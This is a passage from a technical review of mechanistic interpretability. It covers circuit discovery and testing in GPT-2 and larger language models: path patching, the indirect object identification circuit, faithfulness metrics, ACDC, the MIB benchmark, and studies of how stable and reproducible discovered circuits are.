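| Copying effect minus addition effect, top five | 0.139 | 0.492 |
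| Same, for random heads | 0.011 | 0.023 |
| p-value for specificity | 0.078 | 0.001 |

An effect of 0.412 nats means that ablating one of the five heads typically cuts the probability of the correct word by about a third. No control set in either model had as large an effect, which gives p = 0.001, the lowest value possible with 1,000 controls. The rank correlation of 0.974 shows that noise from the choice of prompts had little influence on the order of the heads. Selection bias was probably small as well, but all the prompts had the same form, so the held-out half tested only new words in that form.

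The evidence for specificity in GPT-2 small is much weaker. The difference of 0.139 between tasks implies that the five heads had an average effect of about 0.27 on addition, roughly two-thirds of their effect on copying. Huang repeated the experiment once with 500 prompts per task, after committing to report the result. The heads again had larger effects than both sets of controls, but the difference between tasks fell to 0.056 and the p-value rose to 0.274.

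This doesn't prove that the heads are general-purpose. In the main run, the difference between tasks ranged from −0.130 to 0.163 for the middle 90% of random five-head sets, so only a large difference would have stood out. Much of that range probably comes from real differences between heads, which more prompts would not remove. Addition is also an awkward comparison because GPT-2 small never gave a correct answer, so a lower log-probability for the correct answer isn't clearly a loss of arithmetic ability.

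Huang claims that the five heads have a repeatable effect larger than that of matched controls, but not that they carry out the copying. There is reason for caution because four of the heads are in the first two layers, and the list doesn't include 5.5, the induction head that Zhang and Nanda detected in IOI, even though induction heads copy repeated sequences. The early heads may supply information that many tasks need, and the induction heads may compensate for one another when ablated one at a time.

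Zero ablation could also account for part of the result, since it removes the constant part of each head's output. Huang did not repeat the screen with mean ablation, try other ways of splitting the prompts, or test a model outside the GPT-2 family. The controls average the effects of individual ablations, so they don't show what happens when the five heads are ablated together. The main experiment took 199 seconds on a single CPU, so most of these checks would take minutes.

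## From a list of candidates to an established circuit

Huang showed that five heads in GPT-2 small have a repeatable effect on copying. Calling a set of components a circuit requires evidence for several stronger claims.

### Five claims and their tests

| Claim, from weakest to strongest | Experiment | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The effect is repeatable | Ablate the candidates on new prompts and compare them with matched controls | The effect disappears, or the controls do as much damage |
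| The effect is specific to the task | Ablate the candidates on other tasks | The other tasks suffer as much |
| The candidates work together as a set | Ablate everything else | The behaviour fails, or random sets of the same size do as well |
| Particular connections carry the signal | Replace one component's output only where it enters another | The behaviour doesn't change |
| Each component has the role described | Change only the information it is supposed to carry | The output doesn't change as predicted |

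Each claim needs its own test, because a component can have a well-tested role without being specific to the task. A head that copies names, for example, may do so in many kinds of text. Some results can also appear to refute a claim that is true. For instance, cutting a real connection may change nothing if a backup head takes over.

Huang uses a similar ladder with five rungs: correlation, decodability (whether a classifier can read some information from the activations), intervention effect, specific causal contribution and mechanistic role. A screen starts at the third rung, intervention effect, where Huang places the five copying heads. The comparison with addition gave inconsistent results, so it doesn't support a specific causal contribution in GPT-2 small. The last three rows of the table each cover part of the evidence needed for a mechanistic role.

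### Path patching, step by step

Path patching replaces the output of one component, the sender, only where it enters chosen receivers. Wang and colleagues developed their version for the IOI circuit. To test whether a head affects the queries of the name mover heads, the experimenter takes five steps:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and on a prompt with three unrelated names, and store all the activations.
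2. Set the sender to its output on the three-name prompt, and freeze every other head at its output on the original prompt.
3. Run the model on the original prompt with these settings, letting the MLP blocks and the rescaling respond.
4. Record the queries that the name mover heads compute in this run.
5. Run the model on the original prompt again without freezing anything, but give the name mover heads the recorded queries. The change in the logit difference is the effect of the connection.

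Suppose the sender outputs 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the three-name prompt. A head in between copies the sender's output, and the receiver's query is twice the sender's output plus the copy. On the original prompt, the query is 2 × 1 + 1 = 3. Path patching replaces the sender's direct input to the receiver with 0 but keeps the copy at 1, so the query becomes 2 × 0 + 1 = 1. Replacing the sender's output everywhere would also change the copy to 0 and give a query of 0. The direct connection therefore accounts for 2 of the query's 3 units.

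Because the MLP blocks respond in the third step, a "direct" connection here includes routes through MLP blocks but not through other heads. The direct effect defined earlier instead holds all other components fixed.

The same stored activations can be used for every sender, so testing all 144 heads of GPT-2 small against one group of receivers takes at most 290 runs per prompt pair. Wang and colleagues averaged over more than 200 pairs.

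*The Same But Different* (2024), a comparison of models trained in different languages, notes that path patching on its own identifies only important heads. To find a circuit, the experimenter has to repeat the patching, using the heads found in one round as the receivers in the next. The paper also gives wide adoption as the method's main advantage, since researchers can check new results against old ones. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) treats the method more generally, as a formal way to state which paths through a model matter for a behaviour.

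### Tracing the indirect object circuit from the output

Wang and colleagues started at the logits and worked backwards. At the last token, replacing the direct input from heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 to the logits greatly reduced the logit difference, while replacing the direct input from heads 10.7 and 11.10 greatly increased it. Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 put an average of 59% of their attention on the correct name. The more they attended to a name, the more they raised its logit (a correlation above 0.81), which suggested that they copy whatever they attend to.

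Wang and colleagues next asked what makes these name mover heads attend to "Mary". A head's behaviour depends on its queries, keys and values. The values appeared only to carry the name, and the keys at "Mary" probably contain little about the task because the name comes so early in the sentence. They therefore used path patching to find which heads affect the queries at the last token, and identified four: 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. When they patched all four at once, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". They called these four heads S-inhibition heads.

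The S-inhibition heads mostly attend to the second "John", yet their output contains information about where the first "John" is. Some earlier head must have brought that information to the second "John". Patching into the S-inhibition heads' values revealed four such heads. Two attend from the second "John" to the first, and two are induction heads, which attend to the token after the first "John". An induction head can find that token only if another head has marked it as following "John". Patching into the induction heads' keys located two heads that do this, called previous token heads.

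| Class | Heads | Where path patching found their effect |
|---|---|---|
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Logits |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Logits |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Queries of the name movers |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 3.0, 0.10 | Values of the S-inhibition heads (keys for 0.10) |
| Induction | 5.5, 6.9, 5.8, 5.9 | Values of the S-inhibition heads (keys for 5.8 and 5.9) |
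| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | Keys of the induction heads |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Logits, after ablating the name movers |

Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads when ablating all three name movers lowered the logit difference by only 5%. They suspected that dropout during training had produced these heads, but McGrath and colleagues later found self-repair even without dropout.

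### Testing the roles

An S-inhibition head could steer attention away from "John" by passing on either the name or its position. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues edited the prompts to change one kind of information but not the other, then patched the S-inhibition heads' outputs from the edited prompts into the original ones. The table shows the resulting logit difference.

| Name information | Original position | Opposite position |
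|---|---|---|
| Original name | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Opposite name | 1.77 | −3.16 |

A simple sum approximates all six values, with an average error of 7% of the original logit difference:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

The position variable is 1 for the original position and −1 for the opposite one. The name variable is 1 for the original name, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for the opposite name. The heads carry both kinds of information, but position matters more than twice as much as name. When both are reversed, the model prefers "John" almost as strongly as it originally preferred "Mary".

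Wang and colleagues also tested where the position information comes from. Patching the duplicate token and induction heads from prompts with a different position signal produced at least 88% of the drop from patching the S-inhibition heads. Patching them from prompts with different names in the same positions produced less than 8%. This is strong evidence for the heads' role because the account predicted both the large effect and the near-zero one.

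The account also predicts that the model will make more errors if both names occur twice. Wang and colleagues added a sentence about the correct name, such as "Mary had a good day", just before the sentence in which John gives something away. The share of prompts on which the model preferred the wrong name rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. When the added sentence repeated the subject instead, the share was 0.4%, so the longer prompt was not the cause. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have thought of such prompts without knowing the circuit.

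Several roles remain only partly tested. Induction heads normally help copy a token, but Wang and colleagues did not work out how the ones in this circuit produce a position signal. They also did not check the weights to see whether the duplicate token heads detect matching tokens. Most importantly, the circuit describes only attention heads and leaves every MLP block in place. Ablating any single MLP block after the first did little harm, but ablating all of them together left the model unable to do the task.

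### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues used three criteria to judge the circuit as a whole. Let M be the full model, C the circuit, and F(C) the average logit difference when everything outside C is ablated. C \ K is C with the set K removed.

faithfulness gap = |F(M) − F(C)|

incompleteness for a set K in C = |F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)|

minimality score of component v = |F(C \ K) − F(C \ (K and v))|, for some set K in C that doesn't include v

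A faithful circuit has a small gap between its logit difference and the full model's. The 26 heads, each kept only at the token positions where it has a role, make up 1.1% of all head-position pairs. Their gap was 0.46, so they retained 87% of the model's logit difference of 3.56.

A circuit can be faithful and still leave out half of the mechanism. Suppose a model has two identical chains and produces a logit difference of 3 whether one or both are active. A circuit containing only the first chain has a faithfulness gap of zero. The completeness test can detect the missing chain by removing the same set of components, K, from both the circuit and the model. If K is the whole first chain, the circuit has nothing left and scores 0, while the model still scores 3 because of the second chain, so the incompleteness is 3.

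Completeness requires a small value for every possible K, but 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues tested random subsets, whole classes of heads, and subsets built by a greedy search that added one head at a time to maximize incompleteness. The circuit passed on the random subsets and the classes, but the greedy search found subsets with an incompleteness of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The circuit is therefore incomplete by Wang and colleagues' own criterion, and they could not interpret most of these subsets.

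Wang and colleagues also tested a smaller circuit of 13 heads, which left out the negative and backup name movers and a few weaker heads. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, smaller than the 26-head circuit's, so choosing by faithfulness alone would have favoured it. But it was the worse explanation, because it failed the completeness test even when the heads removed were a random subset or a whole class.

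The minimality test checks whether every component is needed. In the example with two chains, removing part of one chain does nothing while the other works, so K has to be the other chain. For most IOI heads, Wang and colleagues used the rest of the head's class as K, and chose K more carefully for some others. Removing any one head then changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value, or about 0.04. That is a low bar, and being free to choose K for each head makes the test easier to pass.

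### Causal scrubbing and automated pruning

Chan and colleagues proposed causal scrubbing in 2022 to test a complete hypothesis about what information each component carries. The experimenter replaces each component's output with its output on another prompt that the hypothesis treats as equivalent, and repeats this for the component's own inputs, back to the start of the model. If the hypothesis is right, the behaviour should persist even though most activations come from other prompts.

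For example, if the S-inhibition heads carry only the position of the repeated name, replacing their outputs with those from a prompt that has different names in the same positions should not change the logit difference. In the experiment above, this replacement lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to 2.45, so the hypothesis leaves out information that accounts for 31% of it. A hypothesis that passes this test may still be partly wrong, because errors that raise the metric can offset errors that lower it.

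ACDC, the pruning method that discarded one input of an OR in an earlier example, automates the search for connections. It represents the model as a graph and works backwards from the output to the input. At each component, it replaces the signal on each incoming connection in turn with the signal from a corrupted prompt. If the KL divergence from the intact model rises by less than a set threshold, ACDC removes the connection. Otherwise, it restores the original signal. The threshold determines the size of the circuit, so researchers usually try several values.

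*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, the original paper, reports that ACDC recovered most of a circuit that researchers had found by hand, and that it fully recovered the circuits of toy models when it used zero ablation. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), an overview of the field, makes the stronger claim that ACDC rediscovered the complete circuits for IOI and for completing years. ACDC outputs a set of components and connections, and a researcher still has to work out what each one does.

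### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Researchers had mostly compared circuit-finding methods on their own choice of tasks and measures. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, introduced a benchmark with fixed prompt pairs for IOI, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours, and the ARC science questions. It covers four language models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1-8B, and keeps a private test set, which for IOI contains new names and objects. The benchmark measures faithfulness as a fraction:

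f(C) = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

Here m is the logit difference and ∅ is the model with every component ablated. A value of 1 means that the circuit matches the full model. To avoid favouring one circuit size, the benchmark computes f for circuits containing from 0.1% to 100% of the model's connections, then summarises the curve in two ways:

performance ratio = area under f

model distance = area between f and 1

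The two summaries can rank circuits differently. Suppose the helpful components add 5 to the logit difference, the opposing ones subtract 1.5, and the fully ablated model scores 0. A circuit with only the helpful components has f = 5 / 3.5 = 1.43, which raises the performance ratio but also increases the distance from the model. The performance ratio is therefore suited to finding components that help with the task, and the distance to explaining everything the model does, including heads such as 10.7.

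Mueller and colleagues got the best results from attribution methods, such as EAP-IG, and from mask optimisation, which uses training to choose which connections to keep. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) updated the results after three teams submitted eight more methods for finding circuits. The table gives model distances on the private test set, where lower is better.

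| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Llama-3.1-8B | Arithmetic, Llama-3.1-8B | Colours, Llama-3.1-8B | ARC (challenging), Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| EAP, mean ablation | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| EAP, counterfactual ablation | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG, blending inputs | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.37 |
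| Removing unstable connections (new entry) | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.45 | – |

Attribution methods were close to perfect on IOI and arithmetic but less successful on the science questions. In GPT-2 small, counterfactual ablation produced much better IOI circuits than mean ablation did, perhaps partly because the benchmark also ablates with counterfactual values when it tests a circuit.

The last row comes from a team that recomputed the connection scores on resampled training data and removed connections whose scores kept changing sign. This worked well on IOI but poorly on the colour questions in Llama-3.1-8B. Another team averaged the scores from three attribution methods and a mask-optimisation method. This raised the performance ratio for IOI in GPT-2 small to 2.43, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG with blended inputs.

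A single-component screen ranks whole components, and such a ranking is sometimes a poor basis for a compact circuit. For IOI in GPT-2 small, scoring whole components by attribution patching gave a performance ratio of 0.28, while scoring connections gave 1.20. The benchmark counts a component as all of its outgoing connections, so a circuit built from whole components quickly becomes large. The order reversed on the colour questions in Llama-3.1-8B, where whole components scored 1.69 and connections 1.00.

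The benchmark also includes a model trained to perform IOI through a known circuit. Here, a method's score is the probability that it ranks a connection in the circuit above one outside it. Arad and colleagues report 0.81 for the best method and 0.44 for a random ranking, so even the best method often ranks connections in the wrong order.

### Hypothesis tests on six circuits

A faithfulness score of 87% has no obvious pass mark. Shi and colleagues turned three ideal properties of a circuit into statistical tests.

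1. Equivalence: the circuit should score higher than the full model on about half of the prompts. They allowed anything from 40% to 60%.
2. Independence: after removing the circuit, the rest of the model should have scores unrelated to those of the full model.
3. Minimality: removing any connection should change the circuit's score more than removing a connection from a randomly added path usually does.

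The tests were applied to six circuits. Two were synthetic, made by compiling programs into transformer weights, so the correct circuits were known. The other four came from trained models. Two of these were in GPT-2 small, one for indirect object identification (IOI) and one for completing years. The other two were an induction circuit in a two-layer transformer and a circuit for Python documentation in a four-layer transformer.

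| Circuit | Prompts on which it beats the model | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing a sequence (synthetic) | Always equal | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Computing a proportion (synthetic) | Always equal | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | 3% | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| IOI | 24% | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Completing years | 7% | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Python documentation | 10% | Fail | Fail | Unclear |

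In the accepted version of their paper, Shi and colleagues contradict themselves about the documentation circuit. They count it as minimal in the main text, but state in the appendix that only the induction and synthetic circuits pass, and that fewer than half of the documentation circuit's connections differ significantly from the random ones. The caption of their results table also defines a tick as a rejected null hypothesis, although they treat a tick as a pass in the text.

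The equivalence test is demanding because it ignores the size of the difference between the circuit's score and the model's. A circuit that scored 0.01 below the model on every prompt would fail because it would never outscore the model. Passing equivalence or independence may also be weaker evidence than it appears, because a circuit passes when the test detects no problem, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests miss one.

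Among the circuits from trained models, the IOI and year circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model, and the induction and documentation circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 30%. A random circuit of moderate size usually lacks some connection required for the task. The published circuits still contain surplus parts, since Shi and colleagues removed about 20% of the connections in the IOI circuit and about half of those in the year circuit with little loss of faithfulness.

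They also compared the damage from removing a circuit with that from removing larger and larger random circuits. On the IOI and year-completion tasks, replacing the whole model's activations with counterfactual ones did less damage than replacing only the circuit's. This pattern disappeared with zero ablation. They conclude that the damage from removing a circuit isn't enough to judge its quality, particularly with counterfactual ablation.

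### What a faithfulness score can support

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that seemingly insignificant changes in the ablation method can greatly change a circuit's faithfulness score. They conclude that the score reflects the researchers' choices as well as the circuit, because the ablation determines what task the circuit has to perform.

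For example, averaging a head's output over IOI prompts from one template preserves information about the position of the repeated name. A circuit that lacked the duplicate token and induction heads could then appear faithful, because those heads' mean outputs would still supply that position information.

Mueller and colleagues make the same point about counterfactual prompts. If the edited prompt replaces a name with a random one, the task becomes selecting the correct name over a random one, which is different from naming the indirect object.

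A faithfulness score is still informative if it is reported with the test conditions. In the IOI result, 26 heads and all the MLP blocks retain 87% of the logit difference on prompts from 15 templates when every other head's output is replaced by its average over three-name prompts from the same template. This does not show that the circuit explains 87% of the model's behaviour in general. Faithfulness scores can also be used to compare two circuits, or a circuit with random ones of the same size, provided that the ablation, prompts and metric are the same.

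An experimenter should measure faithfulness with at least two ablation methods. If a circuit scores well under only one, that method's replacement values may be preserving information from components outside the circuit.

### How far the evidence goes in larger models

Finding and scoring a circuit takes mainly computation, so researchers can do it in models with billions of parameters. Testing roles takes more manual work, because each role needs its own hypothesis and edited prompts. Wang and colleagues looked briefly at GPT-2 medium, the next larger model in the family, and again found that only a few heads directly influence the logits. Some of these heads did not attend to either name, so the roles found in the smaller model can't be assumed to apply to the larger one.

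Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, searched GPT-2 small and three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters for circuits behind a preference for living or non-living nouns. For example, a word such as "engineer" fits after "The bridge was inspected by the", while a word such as "storm" fits after "The bridge was flooded by the". The metric was the average logit of several hundred nouns for people minus the average for a similar number of inanimate nouns.

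They ranked connections with EAP-IG on 500 prompt pairs and kept the smallest circuit that reached 85% faithfulness. That circuit contained 1.74% of the connections in Qwen3 4B and 7% to 13% in the other three models. Random circuits of the same size were 86 to 94 percentage points less faithful. This is good evidence that the selected connections work as a set, but the circuits transferred only partly to related tasks.

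The models succeeded on only 45% to 50% of the prompt pairs, compared with 25% expected from guessing. Punzo and colleagues searched for circuits only among those successes, so the circuits explain how the models get the answer right, not how they handle the task in general. The first MLP block was among the most important components in all four models, as one would expect of a general-purpose component. Researchers would need to test its role to determine whether it does anything specific to living things.

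In 2023, Lieberum and colleagues attempted such tests in a much larger model, Chinchilla 70B. They identified heads and MLP blocks that produce the letter of the answer to a multiple-choice question, then examined what some of the heads represent. They proposed that the heads track an answer's place in the list. This explanation worked to some extent for the usual labels A to D, but it accounted for only part of what the heads do when the labels were randomised.

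## What replication of a circuit finding requires

A circuit finding may be a list of connections, a set of components, or an account of what each component does, and a replication can confirm one of these while contradicting another. The result also depends on what the replication changes from the original study.

| What changes | What success shows | What failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (same code and prompts) | The code produces the published numbers | Missing settings, random steps or a different software version |
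| New prompts from the same templates | The result isn't a fluke of the sample | Too few prompts |
| New wording | The result isn't tied to one template | The model may use other components for other wordings |
| Ablation type, metric or discovery method | The result doesn't depend on one procedure | The procedures measure different things, or one of them is misleading |
| Analyst | The written method is complete enough to follow | Unstated choices shaped the result |
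| Training seed | This training tends to produce the mechanism | Training can produce more than one mechanism |
| Model | The mechanism is general | The mechanism is particular to the first model |

The original claim was about one trained model, so a failure in the last two rows does not refute it. A success in the first two rows supports the claim only weakly, because a systematic error, such as the wrong hook that Huang found, can repeat as reliably as a real effect.

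Even published code can fail when rerun. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, found that one of the seven discovery objectives in a public circuit-finding library stops with an error on IOI, the library's own standard task. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* used the same library because the original ACDC code had failed on Pythia models.

### New prompts and new wording

Some circuits are very stable when only the sample of prompts changes. Punzo and colleagues repeated their search for animacy circuits on three randomly drawn sets of prompt pairs. In all four models, the circuits had an overlap of 0.8 to 1.0 (the connections two circuits share, divided by all the connections in either). This rules out sampling noise, but they didn't test other wordings. All the prompts followed one template, "The … was … by the", and they used only pairs that the model answered correctly by a clear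 margin.

Paraphrasing the prompts can change a circuit much more. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) treated circuit discovery as statistical estimation, so a circuit has a variance like any other estimate. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) reports that their study found marked changes in EAP-IG circuits when prompts were reworded to express the same behaviour. The variation isn't necessarily noise. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites work by Franco and colleagues (2026) in which different IOI templates led to systematically different circuits in three models.

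A second way to test a circuit is to keep it fixed and try it on new material. Punzo and colleagues changed the prompts, the target words, or both. The new prompts came from an existing set of passive sentences, and the new targets were names of people and things instead of common nouns. The table gives accuracy.

| What changed | GPT-2 small | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
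| Prompts | 95% | 70% | 91% | 33% |
| Target words | 69% | 83% | 89% | 79% |
| Both | 5% | 47% | 17% | 52% |
| Both, using the full model | 86% | 84% | 94% | 94% |

The full models still did well when both changed, so the circuits lacked something the models use on the new material. The paper also reports faithfulness of 0.86 to 0.92 for this condition, but these values are identical to those for new prompts alone in every model and may be a copying error. When Punzo and colleagues searched again with names as the targets, the new circuits overlapped with the old ones by about 0.4 to 0.7.

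### Mahale's grid of analytic choices

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document their systems' general logic. Mahale asked whether two competent analysts would file the same statement if they studied the same model with the same tool but made different reasonable choices.

The study used GPT-2 small and the indirect object identification (IOI) task. Mahale crossed seven discovery objectives, seven types of ablation, four ways of corrupting the prompts (for the types that use corrupted prompts), four metrics, three size thresholds, two prompt variants and five random samples of prompts. Every option came from a published implementation. Each combination, called a specification, represents the choices one analyst might make. Mahale registered a plan with 18,480 specifications before the main run, and 15,840 remained after one of the objectives proved faulty and was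 dropped. In 8,279 of those, no circuit met the threshold, which left 7,561 circuits.

A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement. The main version gave the part of the model that dominates the circuit (early, middle or late layers) and a size class (sparse, moderate or distributed). With n for the number of circuits that lead to a particular statement and N for the total, the chance that two randomly chosen circuits lead to different statements is:

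disagreement = 1 − [ sum over statements of n(n − 1) ] / [ N(N − 1) ]

| Condition | Pairs with different statements |
|---|---|
| All specifications | 73.2% |
| Same sample of prompts | 73.1% |
| Same ablation type | 70.1% |
| Same metric | 59.4% |
| Same circuit size, and size left out of the statement | 27.1% |

The most common statement, "early layers, distributed", covered 41.1% of the circuits, and the next, "late layers, sparse", covered 28.5%. The median overlap between two circuits was 4%. Changing the sample of prompts made almost no difference, which is consistent with the stability Punzo and colleagues found. Changing the metric made more difference than any other single choice in the grid.

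### How much of the disagreement comes from size

The circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections, and circuits of such different sizes can't overlap much. Even if a circuit of 10 connections lies entirely inside one of 10,000, their overlap is only 0.1%. Mahale reports how many circuits had each size, which is enough to work out the highest overlap possible. If all circuits of one size were identical and every smaller circuit lay inside every larger one, the median overlap would be 5% and the mean 29%. The observed median was 4% and the observed mean 14%. The circuits therefore differ in more than size, but we can learn very little from the median about how much.

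Circuit size also explains part of the conflict between the two most common claims, that a computation is sparse and that it is distributed, because the first comes from small circuits and the second from large ones. Two analysts with the same ranking of connections could reach different conclusions if one kept the top 10 and the other kept the top 10,000.

Mahale recognised the problem and also compared circuits of equal size. Disagreement between these circuits averaged 27.5% when the statement included the size class and 27.1% when it did not. Disagreement was higher between randomly chosen circuits of equal size, at 42.3% with the size class included, so the discovered circuits carry information about the model.

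The disagreement rate was between 34% and 58% at each size from 10 to 2,000 connections, but circuits of 5,000 or 10,000 connections never disagreed with others of their size. Ten-connection circuits were so numerous that they account for almost nine-tenths of the disagreements in the 27.5% average. Accuracy was as low as 51% for the smallest circuits, which is close to guessing if the choice is between two names. An analyst who checked faithfulness would have rejected many of them. But weak circuits don't explain all the disagreement, because the rate was still 51% at 1,000 connections and 57% at 2,000.

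The study has other limits:

- It has one author and covers one model and one task. Mahale had registered a replication on Pythia-160M but had not yet run it.
- The threshold rule discarded 52.3% of the specifications, and very unevenly. It discarded 0.3% of those that used comprehensiveness (the damage from removing the circuit) and 78% of those that used sufficiency (the performance of the circuit alone). More than half of the surviving circuits therefore come from one metric.
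- The statements are a construction. Changing the size cut-offs moved the overall disagreement only between 70% and 77%, but no version says what any component does. Circuits with the same roles could lead to different statements.
- The grid gives every combination equal weight, whereas real analysts would tend to choose similar, recommended settings. On the other hand, it leaves out some defensible options, including optimal ablation.

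The study is good evidence that a summary such as "the behaviour depends on late layers" can reflect the analyst's settings, but weaker evidence about a circuit whose faithfulness and components' roles researchers have tested.

### Different connections, same computation

Two circuits with little overlap may still do the same thing. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tested this on a copying task in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each of the five conditions drew its prompt tokens from one of four frequency bands or from a mixture of all four. For each model and condition, ACDC searched for a circuit on three separate samples of prompts, which gave 75 circuits.

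Two circuits from the same band had an average overlap of 0.80 in the smallest model but only 0.39 in the largest. For circuits from different bands, the average was 0.01 to 0.03 lower. Someone who compared only the lists of connections could conclude that the model treats rare and common words differently.

The paper then tested what the band-specific connections contribute. Starting from the connections found in all five conditions, the researchers added those found in only one and measured the gain in accuracy:

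transfer efficiency = average gain on the other conditions / gain on the circuit's own condition

In Pythia-1.4B, the added connections raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on their own condition and 73.3 points on the others. The efficiency, which is the second gain divided by the first, was 97%, compared with 81% to 96% in the other models. The same number of random connections added only 1 to 3 points. A circuit from one sample of prompts had 99% to 102% of its original accuracy on another sample from the same band.

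High transfer is evidence of a shared mechanism only if transfer is low when the mechanisms differ. This was the case in the small transformers trained on two rules that rely on different components, where transfer efficiency between the rules was about −6%.

The researchers also replaced the whole residual-stream vector at the last token with the one from a prompt in another band. In the four larger models, the output followed the other prompt in at least 94% of cases. This is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism because the replacement worked best in late layers, such as layer 23 of 24 in Pythia-410M. By then the vector may already contain the answer, so copying it would transfer the answer regardless of which mechanism produced it.

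The overlap is probably low because of redundancy. ACDC can keep just one of two interchangeable routes, as with the two inputs of an OR, and small differences between prompts can determine which one it keeps. A smaller set of experiments on subject–verb agreement gave a similar result. Only one of five models showed a reliable advantage for a circuit's own band, and that advantage was 1.9 percentage points.

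### Whether the two studies conflict

Mahale tested whether circuits with low overlap still share a function and concluded that they don't. Two circuits agreed on 60% of examples, meaning that both were right or both were wrong. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, agreement was 78% to 93% for the four larger models.

These percentages aren't comparable because accurate circuits agree often even when their errors are unrelated. With accuracies a and b, the agreement expected by chance is ab + (1 − a)(1 − b). Two circuits that are each right 95% of the time should agree on 90.5% of examples. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

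kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. Mahale's circuits had a kappa of 0.015, and kappa stayed below 0.05 at every circuit size.

The agreement figures in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* are not corrected for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. Circuits in the four larger models had average accuracies of 88% to 96%. At those accuracies, circuits with unrelated errors would agree about 79% to 92% of the time, which is almost exactly the reported range. The case for a shared computation therefore rests on the transfer tests.

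A kappa near zero between two circuits isn't strong evidence that they use different mechanisms. A circuit that performs at chance gives nearly random answers, so it won't agree with another circuit more often than chance predicts. If both circuits are accurate, kappa depends on their few errors, which may come from the values the ablation substituted for the rest of the model. Mahale did not test whether the connections found under one setting improve a circuit found under another.

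The studies also varied different things. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* used one discovery method and one threshold per model, and its circuits in the four larger models kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy. Mahale varied the method and included circuits that hardly worked. The results are compatible because one sound procedure can return many interchangeable circuits even if the circuits from a range of procedures aren't all interchangeable.

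Changing the discovery method can greatly change the result, even on the same task. On the copying task, EAP-IG circuits retained 2% to 15% of the four larger models' accuracy, while ACDC circuits of the same size retained 79% to 99%. The overlap between the two methods' circuits was 0.28 to 0.60. EAP-IG and relevance patching also gave different results in Li and Subramani's experiments.

### Keeping the connections that recur

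If each search returns a somewhat different circuit, an experimenter can run several searches and keep only what the circuits have in common. *CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) applies this to the choice of pruning threshold. It starts from an attribution graph, which shows how learned features affect one another and the output on a single prompt. It prunes the graph several times, each time with a different pair of thresholds (one for features and one for connections), and keeps only the connections that survive every pruning.

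The settings must not form a simple sequence from strict to lenient. If each pruned graph contains the next, the connections common to all of them are just those in the smallest graph. Parekh therefore combined strict thresholds for features with lenient ones for connections, and the reverse. With nine such settings, the pruned graphs for Gemma 2 2B had an average overlap of 0.33, and the common circuit was about 40 times smaller than their union.

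Parekh tested the common circuits on 20 prompts by copying their features from a prompt with a different answer. This shifted the output towards that answer by 19.4 on average, compared with 1.6 for the same number of other features with similar influence. Copying every feature in the union gave 34.2. However, in a smaller analysis, the correlation between a connection's stability and the effect of ablating it was only 0.29. The study covers short factual prompts in two models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, and it varies only the thresholds. Its stability scores don't guarantee any particular error rate.

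Keeping only the connections that appear in every search can also remove parts that the model needs. Suppose a task needs a core plus either route A or route B, and three searches return the core with A, the core with B, and the core with A. Only the core appears in all three, and it can't do the task alone. A majority vote keeps the core and A, which together can do the task.

The copying experiments show the same problem in real models. In Pythia-1.4B, the connections found in all five conditions retained only 14% of the full circuits' accuracy. Adding the connections found in at least three conditions closed at least 99% of the remaining gap in each of the four larger models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* recommends at least three searches and a majority vote, or five searches for models with a billion parameters or more. Repeating the search with ACDC takes a lot of computation, as the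 75 copying circuits required about 736 GPU-hours.

### Certified stability

Anani and colleagues combine voting with a mathematical guarantee. Their method deletes each prompt from the dataset with a fixed probability p, runs the discovery algorithm on the remaining prompts, and repeats this 1,000 times. It certifies a component or connection as part of the circuit if it appears in more than a share t of the runs, such as 95%, and as outside the circuit if it is absent from more than that share. Otherwise the method abstains and leaves it out of the circuit.

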